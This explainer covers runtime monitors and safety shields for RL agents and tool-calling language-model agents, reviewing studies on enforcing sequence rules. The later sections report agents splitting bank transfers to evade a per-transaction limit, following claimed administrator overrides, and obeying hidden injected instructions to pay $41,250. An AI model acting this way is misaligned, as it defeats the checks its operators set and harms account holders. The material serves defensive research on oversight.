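Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would break a rule. One example rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor records whether the program has read a file and, once it has, terminates the program at its first attempt to send a message.

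Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- Each run passes or fails on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a *safety property*. The vehicle rule is a safety property because state 111 is permanent and the vehicle enters it at a definite step. A rule requiring the vehicle to restore its automatic braking at some point after suspending it is not a safety property, because a run that has reached b but not b′ may still comply. A monitor that terminated such runs would stop some acceptable ones, and a monitor that waited might wait forever.

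A deadline turns this into a safety property, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps but not one counted in seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. If the braking must be back on within 20 commands, the monitor can terminate the program just before the limit. The run then formally complies with the rule, but the vehicle's braking is still off.

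For the guarantee to hold, the monitor must also receive every relevant step, and the monitored program must not be able to change the monitor's stored state. In the vehicle, every command must therefore pass through the monitor, and the learned policy must not be able to write to the flags.

### Replacing and delaying actions

Terminating the control program of a moving vehicle is rarely a good response. The monitor can instead refuse b and let the agent choose another command, or issue n itself. Refusing a step allows the mission to continue, but Schneider found that adding this option doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable rules.

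Delaying actions enlarges the class of enforceable policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then release them once the series is complete and legal. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule that a half-finished transaction is a breach but a finished one is not, which a monitor that only stops runs can't do.

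Ligatti and colleagues note that delaying an action fails if the action needs an outside response, such as an email that requires a reply, or if its effect depends on when it happens. Most vehicle commands have both problems. The agent chooses its next command after observing the effect of v, and raising the speed ten seconds late has a different effect from raising it on time. Delay is more useful if the agent submits a whole plan before departure, because the monitor can then check the full sequence before releasing any of it.

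### When the environment completes the breach

An event other than a command can complete a breach of the vehicle rule, as in the earlier example of a braking fault. People may also step into the road, which turns D on. If V and B are already on, the state changes from 011 to 111, and the monitor has no command to block.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended Schneider's theory to such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of its rules forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking logins, even though it can't prevent failures. Another rule requires the system to answer each request within three time units. No monitor can enforce that rule, because a tick of the clock completes the breach and a monitor can only observe ticks.

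This amounts to the control-theory test described earlier, which requires the last step of every breach to be an action the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues show that, for any rule a finite automaton can express, a program can check whether the rule passes this test and, if it does, construct the monitor.

The vehicle rule fails this test once people can step into the road, so the designer again needs the least restrictive rule that a monitor can enforce. Schneider warns that a stricter rule can have serious drawbacks, since the strictest rule forbids every action.

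### Computing the safe set backwards

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. A program starts with the set of forbidden states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the run into the set whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the safe set. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

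For the vehicle, suppose people may step into the road at any moment, even just before a command takes effect.

1. The set starts with 111.
2. The program adds 011. The agent can issue v′ or b′ there, but people may step out before either takes effect.
3. It finds nothing else to add. In each of the other states V or B is off, and n keeps it off, so people stepping into the road cause no breach.

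Six states remain, those in which V and B are not both on: 000, 100, 010, 001, 110 and 101. To keep the agent in them, the shield must block b whenever the speed is raised and v whenever the braking is suspended.

This also bars the combination on empty roads, where the original rule allowed it. It blocks as many harmless sequences as the earlier ban on d together with v, but the shield no longer needs to detect people because its rule doesn't include D.

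Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give the general recursion for runs of H steps. Let U be the set of forbidden states and Δₕ(s, a) the set of states that can follow action a in state s at step h, however unlikely they are. Then:

U_H = U

Uₕ = Uₕ₊₁ ∪ {s : for every action a, Δₕ(s, a) contains a state in Uₕ₊₁}

Aₕ(s) = {a : Δₕ(s, a) contains no state in Uₕ₊₁}

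Uₕ is the set of states to avoid at step h, and Aₕ(s) is the set of safe actions in state s at that step. A learned policy can avoid every forbidden state only if the starting state is outside U₁.

In state 011, v′ can lead to 001, to 101 if people step out after it takes effect, or to 111 if they step out before it does. Every other command can also lead to 111, so 011 joins the set in the first round. In 010, n can lead only to 010 or 110, so 010 stays out of the set. But b can lead from 010 to 011 or 111, so b isn't on the list of safe actions for 010.

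If commands instead always take effect before people can reach the road, state 011 has a way out through v′, so the recursion leaves it out of the set. But b is still unsafe in 010, because people could step out immediately afterwards. A vehicle that starts in 000 therefore never reaches 011 under either assumption.

With a more detailed model, the shield can allow some of the behaviour it would otherwise block. Suppose the sensors detect people at least one step before they can reach the road, and v′ takes effect within that step. The shield can then allow V and B together while nobody is near and trigger v′ when someone appears. If slowing down takes four steps, the sensors must detect people at least four steps ahead. Unlike the stricter shield, this one is safe only if the sensors detect every person in time.

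### Shields that accept some risk

Worst-case reasoning can leave an agent with very few permitted actions. If a fault can also suspend the vehicle's braking at any moment, v is never safe, because the fault could follow it and people could then step out. The shield would have to ban raised speed altogether, even if the fault occurred only once in ten years.

A probabilistic shield instead blocks an action only if it is too risky. In the version Könighofer and colleagues favour, an action is safe if the chance of reaching a forbidden state within the next h steps is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Without this limit on steps, even tiny risks would eventually add up to near certainty, and the shield would block nearly everything. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

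The shield's check relies on the agent acting safely afterwards, so it can allow too much risk over a whole run. In a small example, an agent makes four choices between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. The risk over the run must not exceed 10%, so the agent may take B at most once. However, the shield allows B at every step, because each time the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B all four times has about a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴).

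This is a cumulative-action failure of the shield itself. The shield could prevent it by counting the risks already taken, as the accumulated-risk rule does. Könighofer and colleagues prefer not to, because accumulated risk is hard to compute and counting it blocks actions over earlier risks that did no harm. But if the prohibition limits the risk of a whole run, a shield that ignores earlier risks does not enforce it.

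*ProSh* (2025) adds the remaining budget to the state. Its shield adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions before the agent samples one, so that exploration also stays within budget. The guarantee depends on the error in a learned estimate of future cost. In one version of the method, halving this error takes about four times as much data.

Könighofer and colleagues also tested the effect of ε on a simulated delivery drone, using a horizon of 20 steps. In each grid cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course and possibly into a building. With ε at 0, which allowed no risk, the agent learned a long detour around the buildings. The agents with ε at 0.03 and 0.05 flew between the buildings, keeping slightly further from the walls than an agent without a shield. They learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with ε at 0. Lower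 values of ε led to fewer violations during training.

### Offering a list or correcting the choice

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. The list works like the masks used in training, and the agent still makes the final choice. The learning algorithm must be able to accept a list, which versions of several common algorithms can do. Replacing unsafe choices works with almost any algorithm, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that it can slow exploration and make it harder for the agent to learn which action earned a reward.

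Suppose the agent proposes b in state 110 and the shield issues n instead. If the algorithm credits the reward to b, the agent learns that b is as good as n there and has no reason to stop proposing it. Könighofer and colleagues therefore credit the reward to the action the shield chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same advice.

In another drone experiment, Könighofer and colleagues used a list to protect the agent from a second drone, which they modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded agent never collided and learned its task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned similar rewards but only after many collisions. Both drone experiments used lists, so they don't show whether correction would have done worse.

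A designer who uses correction has to choose the replacement action. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), shields commonly pick a safe action at random or switch to a fixed controller, regardless of how the replacement affects the rest of the task. Their shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead and updates the agent's action values accordingly. In grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a simpler solution for Q-learning. It takes the allowed action with the highest value in the agent's Q-table.

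### Replacing an action with the nearest safe one

If an action is a number, such as a speed, the shield can replace an unsafe value with the nearest safe one, which is called *projection*. If the limit near people is 20 kilometres an hour, the shield changes both 25 and 80 to 20. The agent receives the same reward for either proposal, so it can't learn from the reward that 25 was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and study how it affects two ways of building the shield into training.

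The first treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent learns the value of the speeds it proposes, and the learning algorithm stays the same. The second makes the shield the last layer of the learned policy's neural network. Training then calculates how a small change in the proposed speed would change the corrected one. Proposals of 80 and 79 are both corrected to 20, so at 80 the calculation gives no direction for improvement.

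Markgraf and colleagues compared the two positions of the shield on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy management task, with seven training runs per method. The position made no difference for an algorithm that learns action probabilities. For an algorithm that learns a fixed action for each state, treating the shield as part of the environment worked clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum.

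A penalty for each correction reduces the problem. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared distance between the proposed and corrected speeds, an agent whose speed is corrected to 20 loses 2.5 points for proposing 25 and 360 for proposing 80. When both arrangements included penalties or similar additions, building the shield into the learned policy worked as well as or better than treating it as part of the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Treating the shield as part of the environment, with a modest penalty, is therefore a sensible place to start. The size of the penalty needs testing, because large penalties sharply reduced performance on the pendulum task.

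Projection also assumes a single nearest safe action. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe and equally close to the agent's proposal. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning any value between two safe values is also safe, but this is false for steering around an obstacle. The vehicle's d, v and b have no distances between them, so its shield needs a different way to choose a replacement.

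### Exact and learned models

The backward computation needs a model of what can follow each action. A designer can write this model by hand for the vehicle's flags. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world and calculates the risk of every action in every state. If neither method is possible, the shield has to learn its model from experience.

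He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, tested a method called latent shielding. The agent learns to predict future states in a compressed form and whether each one violates the rule. Before each action, the shield samples several predicted futures and replaces the action if too many contain a violation. He and colleagues compared latent shielding with no shield and with a shield that looked ahead in the actual simulator. Each figure is an average over five trained agents.

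| Task and measure | No shield | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fixed grid, violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Fixed grid, test reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| Changing grid, violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Changing grid, violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Changing grid, test reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |

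The learned model reduced test violations by a factor of about seven but prevented few of the training violations in the changing grid, because the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. In a third task, a car had to stop close to a cliff edge with controls that sometimes stuck. When the controls stuck half the time, violation rates per test episode were similar with the learned model (0.18) and the simulator (0.22), compared with 0.54 without a shield. When they stuck a tenth of the time, none of the three agents went over the edge in testing, and the one with the learned shield earned the least reward.

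Xiong and colleagues also start without a model, but they prove a limit on the violations during learning. Their algorithm first treats every action as safe, then adds each next state it observes to Δ and repeats the backward computation. Apart from a fixed amount at the start, the total violation grows at most with roughly the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. When the policy prohibits harming people, the early violations are still unacceptable, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator.

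### How far to look ahead

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can let the agent enter a state where a breach beyond those steps is already unavoidable. Suppose a vehicle moves four cells per step and can slow down by one cell per step. Even if it brakes at once, it will travel 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells, so it will hit a wall in the sixth cell on the third step. A shield with a two-step horizon will not detect this crash until one step later, when it is too late to prevent it.

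He and colleagues used horizons of two steps in the grid worlds and six for the car. Their method samples the futures the agent is most likely to choose. This saves enough computation to look further ahead, but it can miss unlikely futures.

The backward computation shows how long the search horizon has to be. If the computation stops adding states after k rounds, a full search k + 1 steps ahead classifies every action the same way as an unlimited search. For the vehicle's flags, k is 1, so two steps are enough. If the model is too large for the backward computation, the designer can at least make the horizon longer than the vehicle's stopping time.

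### A wrong model or missing observations

A shield guarantees safety only within its model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that if the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not prevent the agent from reaching it. The shield also cannot correct a vision system that mistakes a person for a post.

Model errors can show up in the logs before they cause a breach. After each action, the monitor can check whether the model listed the new state as possible. If the braking goes off without b and the model has no such event, the model is wrong, even if the road was empty. The designer can then add the event and recompute the safe set.

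Learned probabilities need a margin for error. If nobody steps into the road in 100 observed passes, a simple estimate puts the chance at zero. But if the passes are independent, a true chance of 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* showed experimentally that shields built on single estimates can violate safety. Its shield uses a range for each probability, gives a guarantee with high confidence, and becomes less restrictive as more data narrows the ranges. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) enlarges the safe set and certifies it in separate steps, and the shield uses the certified result.

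A learned shield can also be too strict at first. If it starts by labelling every state unsafe, the agent can't explore and collect the data that would correct the shield. He et al. therefore left their shield off for the first 10 training episodes in the grid worlds, then used it in every third episode, then every second, and in every episode after the 30th. In the fixed grid, agents trained this way earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start.

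If the shield can't observe the full state, it must allow only the actions that are safe in every state consistent with its readings. Suppose the speed is normal and the brake sensor has failed. The vehicle could be in 000 or 001, so the shield must block v until the reading returns. In the logs, the number of blocked commands rises whenever a sensor drops out. Könighofer and colleagues note that exact shields for partly observed environments can be impossible to compute, but cautious shields of this kind exist for non-trivial examples.

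### No safe action left

An unexpected event may put the vehicle in state 011 despite the shield, or the vehicle may restart there after a fault. The list of safe actions is then empty, and published methods differ on what happens next. Könighofer and colleagues recommend either a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or the action with the lowest risk. The shield tested by He and colleagues takes a random action. Because no action in such a state can rule out a violation, Xiong and colleagues' algorithm ignores safety there and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

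Only the first approach is acceptable for a real vehicle, because actions that can't guarantee safety may still differ greatly in risk. In 011, v′ or b′ prevents a breach unless people step out first, while n leaves the vehicle exposed for another step. The monitor should record every empty list, even if no breach follows. Empty lists that cluster at one place or after one kind of event point to a gap in the model.

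Separate shields can also leave the agent with no action that all of them permit. Schneider showed that monitors that only stop runs avoid this problem, because stopping satisfies all of them. But suppose one shield forbids a vehicle to stand on a railway crossing and another forbids it to drive towards people. If people block the exit while the vehicle is on the crossing, the first shield allows only driving on and the second allows only stopping. Running the backward computation on both rules together prevents this conflict, because it makes the vehicle wait before the crossing until there is room beyond it.

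### Fallbacks that cause harm

The railway crossing also shows that stopping isn't always safe. A drone can't safely stop its motors in the air, and landing is dangerous if there are people below. Terminating the vehicle's control program may leave it rolling at speed with the braking still suspended. In the logs, such failures appear as harm soon after an intervention, when the shield rather than the agent was choosing the commands.

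The designer should therefore model the fallback as an action, including the time it takes and the events that can occur meanwhile. A state belongs in the safe set only if the vehicle can complete some fallback from there without a breach. If no fixed fallback works in every state, the designer can use a recovery policy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a separately trained policy that steers the agent out of risky regions. Because the recovery policy is learned, the shield has to check its commands too.

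### An agent that relies on correction

An agent can perform well under a shield without learning to avoid unsafe actions. In one illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, the agent's proposed actions never moved into the safe set, because the correction made them all equally good. Such an agent would breach the rule as soon as the shield failed or was removed, much as one of the Atari agents did without its mask.

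The sign of this problem is an intervention rate that stays level while the reward rises. A designer can confirm it by turning the shield off in simulation and counting breaches. He et al. replace the reward with a punishment whenever the shield intervenes, so that the agent gradually stops proposing unsafe actions. Markgraf et al. penalize the size of each correction for the same purpose. The learned policy still cannot replace the shield under either method, and in the navigation task the penalties slightly reduced performance for one of the two algorithms.

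## Applying sequence rules to language-model agents that call tools

A language-model agent is a text-writing model, like the one behind a chatbot, connected to tools that read files, query databases, send messages or move money. The model acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. The software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code work this way. If a permission check passes or blocks each call separately, the agent can break a prohibition by combining permitted calls, as the vehicle does with d, v and b.

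### The session as a trajectory

The terms of reinforcement learning apply directly to language-model agents that call tools. The model is the learned policy, because it assigns a probability to each call it might make next. A tool call is an action, and the session, from the first message to the last call, is the trajectory. The state is the text so far, which contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and every earlier call with its result.

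The state therefore normally includes the agent's own past calls, unlike the state of the vehicle agent, which observed only its location. A language-model agent that has just sent $1,000 has a record of the transfer, at least until the session grows too long for the model to read in full. The checker is more likely to lack a record of earlier calls, since it may receive only the current one.

A paper accepted by the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026 argues that many safety problems of AI agents are known reinforcement learning problems. The argument works well for writing rules, because a monitor for an agent's session can use the same flags, order rules and running totals as a vehicle monitor. Methods for enforcing the rules are harder to carry over.

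Tool calls have open-ended arguments. The vehicle's designer can list how each of its seven commands changes the flags. But a transfer tool with 100 payees and any amount up to $1,000 in whole cents allows 10 million different calls, and the body of an email allows far more. The monitor therefore has to compute its flags from the arguments. It can compare an amount with a limit exactly, but it has no exact test for whether a paragraph of free text reveals a trade secret.

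There is also no reliable model of what a tool call will do. The backward computation that produces a shield requires a list of the states that can follow each action. Nobody can list those states for a tool that runs any shell command or opens any web page, so the designs published in 2026 work without a full look-ahead.

Software agents are easier to control than the vehicle in one respect. Refusing a call usually leaves accounts and files unchanged, whereas a vehicle may keep rolling after a command is refused. But a refusal can still cause problems when a job is half finished. For example, if an agent has cancelled a booking and the check then refuses the replacement, the customer is left without a booking.

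### An experiment with split transfers

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether models that refuse a forbidden request in words also refuse when they have the tools to carry it out. They used two models with freely available weights, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and also banned splitting a payment to get round the limit. The prompts were ordinary work requests rather than attacks, and each ran in three conditions:

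- without tools, so that the model could only answer in text
- with a transfer tool that carried out forbidden transfers and recorded them
- with a transfer tool that blocked forbidden transfers

Testing two models on 50 prompts of each of five kinds, under three conditions, gave 1,500 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

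| Kind of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Request that requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed administrator override | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Averaged over the five kinds, the rates are 57% for Llama and 35% for Mistral.

Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. Mistral broke them on 18% of the arithmetic prompts, 18% of the emergency prompts and 2% of the override prompts, although the paper's abstract states that both models complied perfectly. Mistral's rate on the emergency prompts was also 18% with tools. However, the rates with and without tools measure different things, because a model without tools can break the rules only by giving bad advice.

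Yu, Carroll and Bentley report attempted and completed breaches separately for one group, Llama's arithmetic prompts. The model attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. They interpret the gap as evidence that counting only completed breaches misses many blocked attempts.

Counting the two conditions together could produce the same gap. The figures refer to 100 runs, which at 50 prompts per condition would be 50 with blocking and 50 without. If the model attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 runs of each condition, only the 41 attempts without blocking could succeed, giving an attempt rate of 82% and a success rate of 41%. The gap would then reflect only how many runs had blocking.

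In one prompt, the user asked for a transfer of $2,000, mentioned the $1,000 limit and called the payment an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused because the amount was over the limit. When its tool carried out every transfer, the model said it would make two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. When its tool blocked forbidden transfers, the model tried to send $2,000 at once and failed.

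The difference between the two tool conditions is puzzling. The models ran at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable output, and according to the paper, they received the same observations in both conditions. The first call should therefore have been the same. Small numerical differences between runs can change the output even at temperature 0, so a single case is weak evidence of how the model responds to blocking.

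Only the pair of $1,000 transfers is a cumulative-action failure, because a per-action check can stop a single $2,000 transfer. Yu, Carroll and Bentley write that agents split a transfer "in several instances" but don't say how many, so the share of split transfers among the breaches is unknown, and the rates in the table are not rates of cumulative-action failure.

These results are also a poor guide to how current agents behave in ordinary use, because both models were old by 2026 and the prompts were stress tests. But the case shows that a model can split a payment without being tricked, when splitting is the easiest way to do what the user asked.

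### Whether splitting breaks the limit

The two transfers in the experiment broke the written rules, which banned splitting. If the rules had only limited each transaction to $1,000, both transfers would have complied. They might still have defeated the limit's purpose, depending on why the bank had set it.

If the bank wants to cap the cost of one mistyped payment at $1,000, two transfers that a person confirms separately may still serve that purpose. If it wants a manager to approve every large payment, splitting a payment avoids the approval. If it wants to limit how much an agent can lose in a day, a limit per transaction is the wrong rule, because twenty unrelated payments of $1,000 would also comply with it.

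For the last two purposes, the bank needs a running total and has to decide which transfers to add together. Totaling by payee and day makes the second $1,000 transfer the completing action, but it also blocks payment of the second of two genuine invoices from one supplier. Totaling the transfers that serve one request comes closer to the purpose of a manager's approval, but the checker then has to know which request each transfer serves. If it relies on the agent to identify the request, the agent may misidentify it. A cautious compromise is to total by payee and ask a person, rather than refuse the transfer, when the total passes the limit.

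### A joint policy for a chain of tools

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different combination, in which an agent reads an internal document with one tool and posts it to an outside server with another. (A different Schneider wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*.) The paper cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

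The Dynamic Security Control Compositor design requires a written policy for every tool. The policy states how sensitive the tool's data is (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether the data may leave the organisation, and whether the tool sends data out. It also lists the network zones where the tool may run, the longest session allowed and the security controls that apply. When an agent requests a set of tools for a session, the Compositor combines their policies in four steps.

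1. It rejects the set if two policies contradict each other, for example if one bans sending data outside and another permits work on the public internet.
2. For each security control, it adopts the strictest setting of any tool.
3. It gives the whole session the highest sensitivity of any tool, applies any ban on sending data to every tool, and keeps only the network zones that all the tools share. It rejects the set if no zone is left, or if a tool that sends data outside would share a session with confidential or restricted data.
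4. It rejects the set if the resulting flow of data violates one of the settings from step 2.

Checking tools only in pairs would miss some conflicts among three. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so the Compositor rejects the set. The vehicle rule likewise allows any two of d, v and b but not all three.

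During a session, the Compositor records the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has touched and whether any of that data must stay inside. If any must, a call to a tool that sends data out ends the session. The four sensitivity levels and the yes-or-no entry give eight states, as many as the vehicle's monitor has, but no event clears the Compositor's record. This is prudent because the data may still be in the text the model reads, but it also means that after touching one file that must stay inside, the agent cannot use any tool that sends data out for the rest of the session.

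Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues applied the four steps to a catalogue of 32 tools that share 16 policies. In the default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the set, the Compositor blocked 95 of the 120 possible pairs of policies and 535 of the 560 triples. A looser mode without this requirement blocked 51 pairs and 339 triples. The test did not involve an agent, so these figures don't show how many breaches the Compositor would stop or how much legitimate work it would block. The researchers acknowledge that the figures depend on how a catalogue spreads its tools over the four levels, and they give no figure for delay.

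Judging by the catalogue, the lost work could be considerable. The catalogue classes file reading as confidential and web search as a tool that sends data out, so both modes refuse a coding agent that requests both. The default mode also refuses file reading together with the shell, which has a higher level. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that people can notice and correct a wrongful block but cannot undo a leak.

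Three worked scenarios illustrate the run-time record. In one, an agent reads public documents, queries salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the Compositor blocks the upload. But given the catalogue's labels, the four steps would have ruled out combining the database and upload tools before the session began. The record is more useful when a tool's label understates what it can open, as when a file reader cleared for internal data opens a restricted memo.

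### Rules over ordered calls

The Compositor's four steps ignore the order of the calls, so they forbid an agent from posting a public notice and then reading a confidential file. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) includes the order in the rule. It uses Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which the designer states facts and rules, and a solver works out what follows from them.

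In their example, a database tool reads records and a project-management tool then updates an item on GitHub, an outside service. The task permits each call. The rule blocks the workflow if four conditions hold:

- one call comes before another
- the earlier call reads sensitive data
- the later call changes something in an outside service
- no written exception allows this flow

This rule checks only the order of the calls and does not trace the data, so an agent that looks up a customer record and then closes an unrelated GitHub ticket also triggers it, unless the designer has written an exception.

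*ToolGuardian* gathers facts about each tool from its description, source code and system calls, and from trial runs against simulated services. These facts partly make up for the lack of a model of the tools' effects, but trial runs reveal only the behaviour they trigger.

Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and 8 with several. The rules, an ordinary program with the same checks, and a language model given the same facts and full instructions all judged every scenario correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show that the rules work as intended but show little about how they would handle unfamiliar workflows.

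In a more informative test, Ravindran and Deochake removed the checks on combinations from the ordinary program. The program still judged all 12 single calls correctly but allowed 4 multi-call workflows that it should have blocked. When they removed the explicit rules from the language model's instructions, the model wrongly blocked 4 cases and missed 1 breach.

*ToolGuardian* also examines tools before anyone uses them. With the evidence that gave the best results, the logic rules rejected 6 of 8 malicious tools and none of 8 benign ones, but they restricted all 8 of the benign ones. Ravindran and Deochake call the solver's delay negligible without giving a figure. They tested only short workflows and leave longer histories to future work.

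### Gates compiled from a written policy

Many organisations already have a written policy for their staff. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns such a document into a gate that checks each tool call. A language model proposes rules from the document's sentences, and a fixed program repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The gate then applies the remaining rules without calling a language model.

Each rule links a condition to a set of tools. For example, *NOMOS* turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the reservation is in basic economy. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so a claim by the agent that the user has approved a payment has no effect.

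The repair step matters because many of the proposed rules could not have worked. One sentence required the agent to authenticate the user first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. This and other structural faults affected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. In a separate trial without any checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

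Most *NOMOS* rules judge a single call using better information. For example, whether a reservation is in basic economy doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. *Policy-Invisible Violations* is about checks of this type. They catch a call that looks acceptable only when a relevant fact is missing, but they miss violations caused by a combination of calls that are each acceptable even when all the facts are known.

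The rule on confirmations is an exception. The agent needs the user's explicit yes before changing a booking, and the gate cancels that yes once the agent has used it. If the agent makes two changes after one yes, the second is a completing action. This sequence rule accounted for 61% of the gate's 226 refusals in the airline tests and 84% of its 208 refusals in the shop tests.

Yu, Kim and Choi ran these tests on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with the model gemma-4-26B as the agent. They measured breaches with a separate set of handwritten rules. The gate reduced the share of data changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. If one yes can approve a whole batch of changes, the rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop.

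The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate on, so some of the drop in breaches came from doing less. But it completed the task without a breach in 47.6% of conversations, up from 32.4%. In the shop, this share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but nearly all of that gain disappears if a single yes is allowed to cover a batch of changes.

The amount of legitimate work lost varied widely on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the files and messages an agent reads. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed without an attack.

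| Setting | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main cause is a rule that lets the agent send or write only to targets the user has named. In banking, the rule also allows payees from the account's history. In much of the Slack work, the agent acts on links and channels it finds by reading, and the gate cannot distinguish these from an attacker's.

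The gate takes about 3 microseconds per decision. When Yu, Kim and Choi instead had a language model read the conversation before every change, the average airline simulation took 37.1 seconds rather than 21.3.

The banking tests also contain a clear cumulative-action failure. The gate refused every attempted call that carried the attacker's account or password, but it keeps no running totals. In 11 of 140 attacked runs, a second agent, Llama 3.3 70B, obeyed hidden instructions and paid a total of $41,250 to people already in the account's history. Four transfers of $10,000 made up most of this total, in a task where the user had only asked a question. The gate allowed each transfer because the payee was known.

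A confirmation that expires after one use would have required four approvals. An early version of the banking policy included a confirmation step, but Yu, Kim and Choi replaced it because the benchmark's simulated users give a single instruction and cannot confirm. They propose, but have not tested, a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment. A running total for each payee would also have limited the loss.

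### A model that judges whole trajectories

In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter language model to judge complete trajectories. The model reads the trajectory and short descriptions of the safety policies in a library. It selects up to five policies that seem to apply, receives their full text, and then labels the trajectory safe or unsafe, with a reason.

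Training began with more than 20,000 artificial trajectories, each labelled with the right policy and verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for using a valid format and choosing the right policy and verdict. During this stage, the share of cases in which the model picked the right policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the policies and mixed in irrelevant and invented ones to stop the model from memorising positions or names.

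*RePolicy* tested its model on 7,369 trajectories from six benchmarks. The model averaged 88.2 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe trajectories flagged. The best of 19 other systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 84.2.

The scores behind the average vary widely by benchmark. On OpenAgentSafety, *RePolicy* scored 62.8, the highest of the systems compared. That score means at least 37% of its alarms were false or it missed at least 37% of the unsafe trajectories. The same model had scored 72.2 there before the reinforcement learning stage. On AgentHazard it scored 99.2, which means it flagged about 98.4% of the trajectories. Every trajectory in that set is unsafe, so the score does not measure false alarms.

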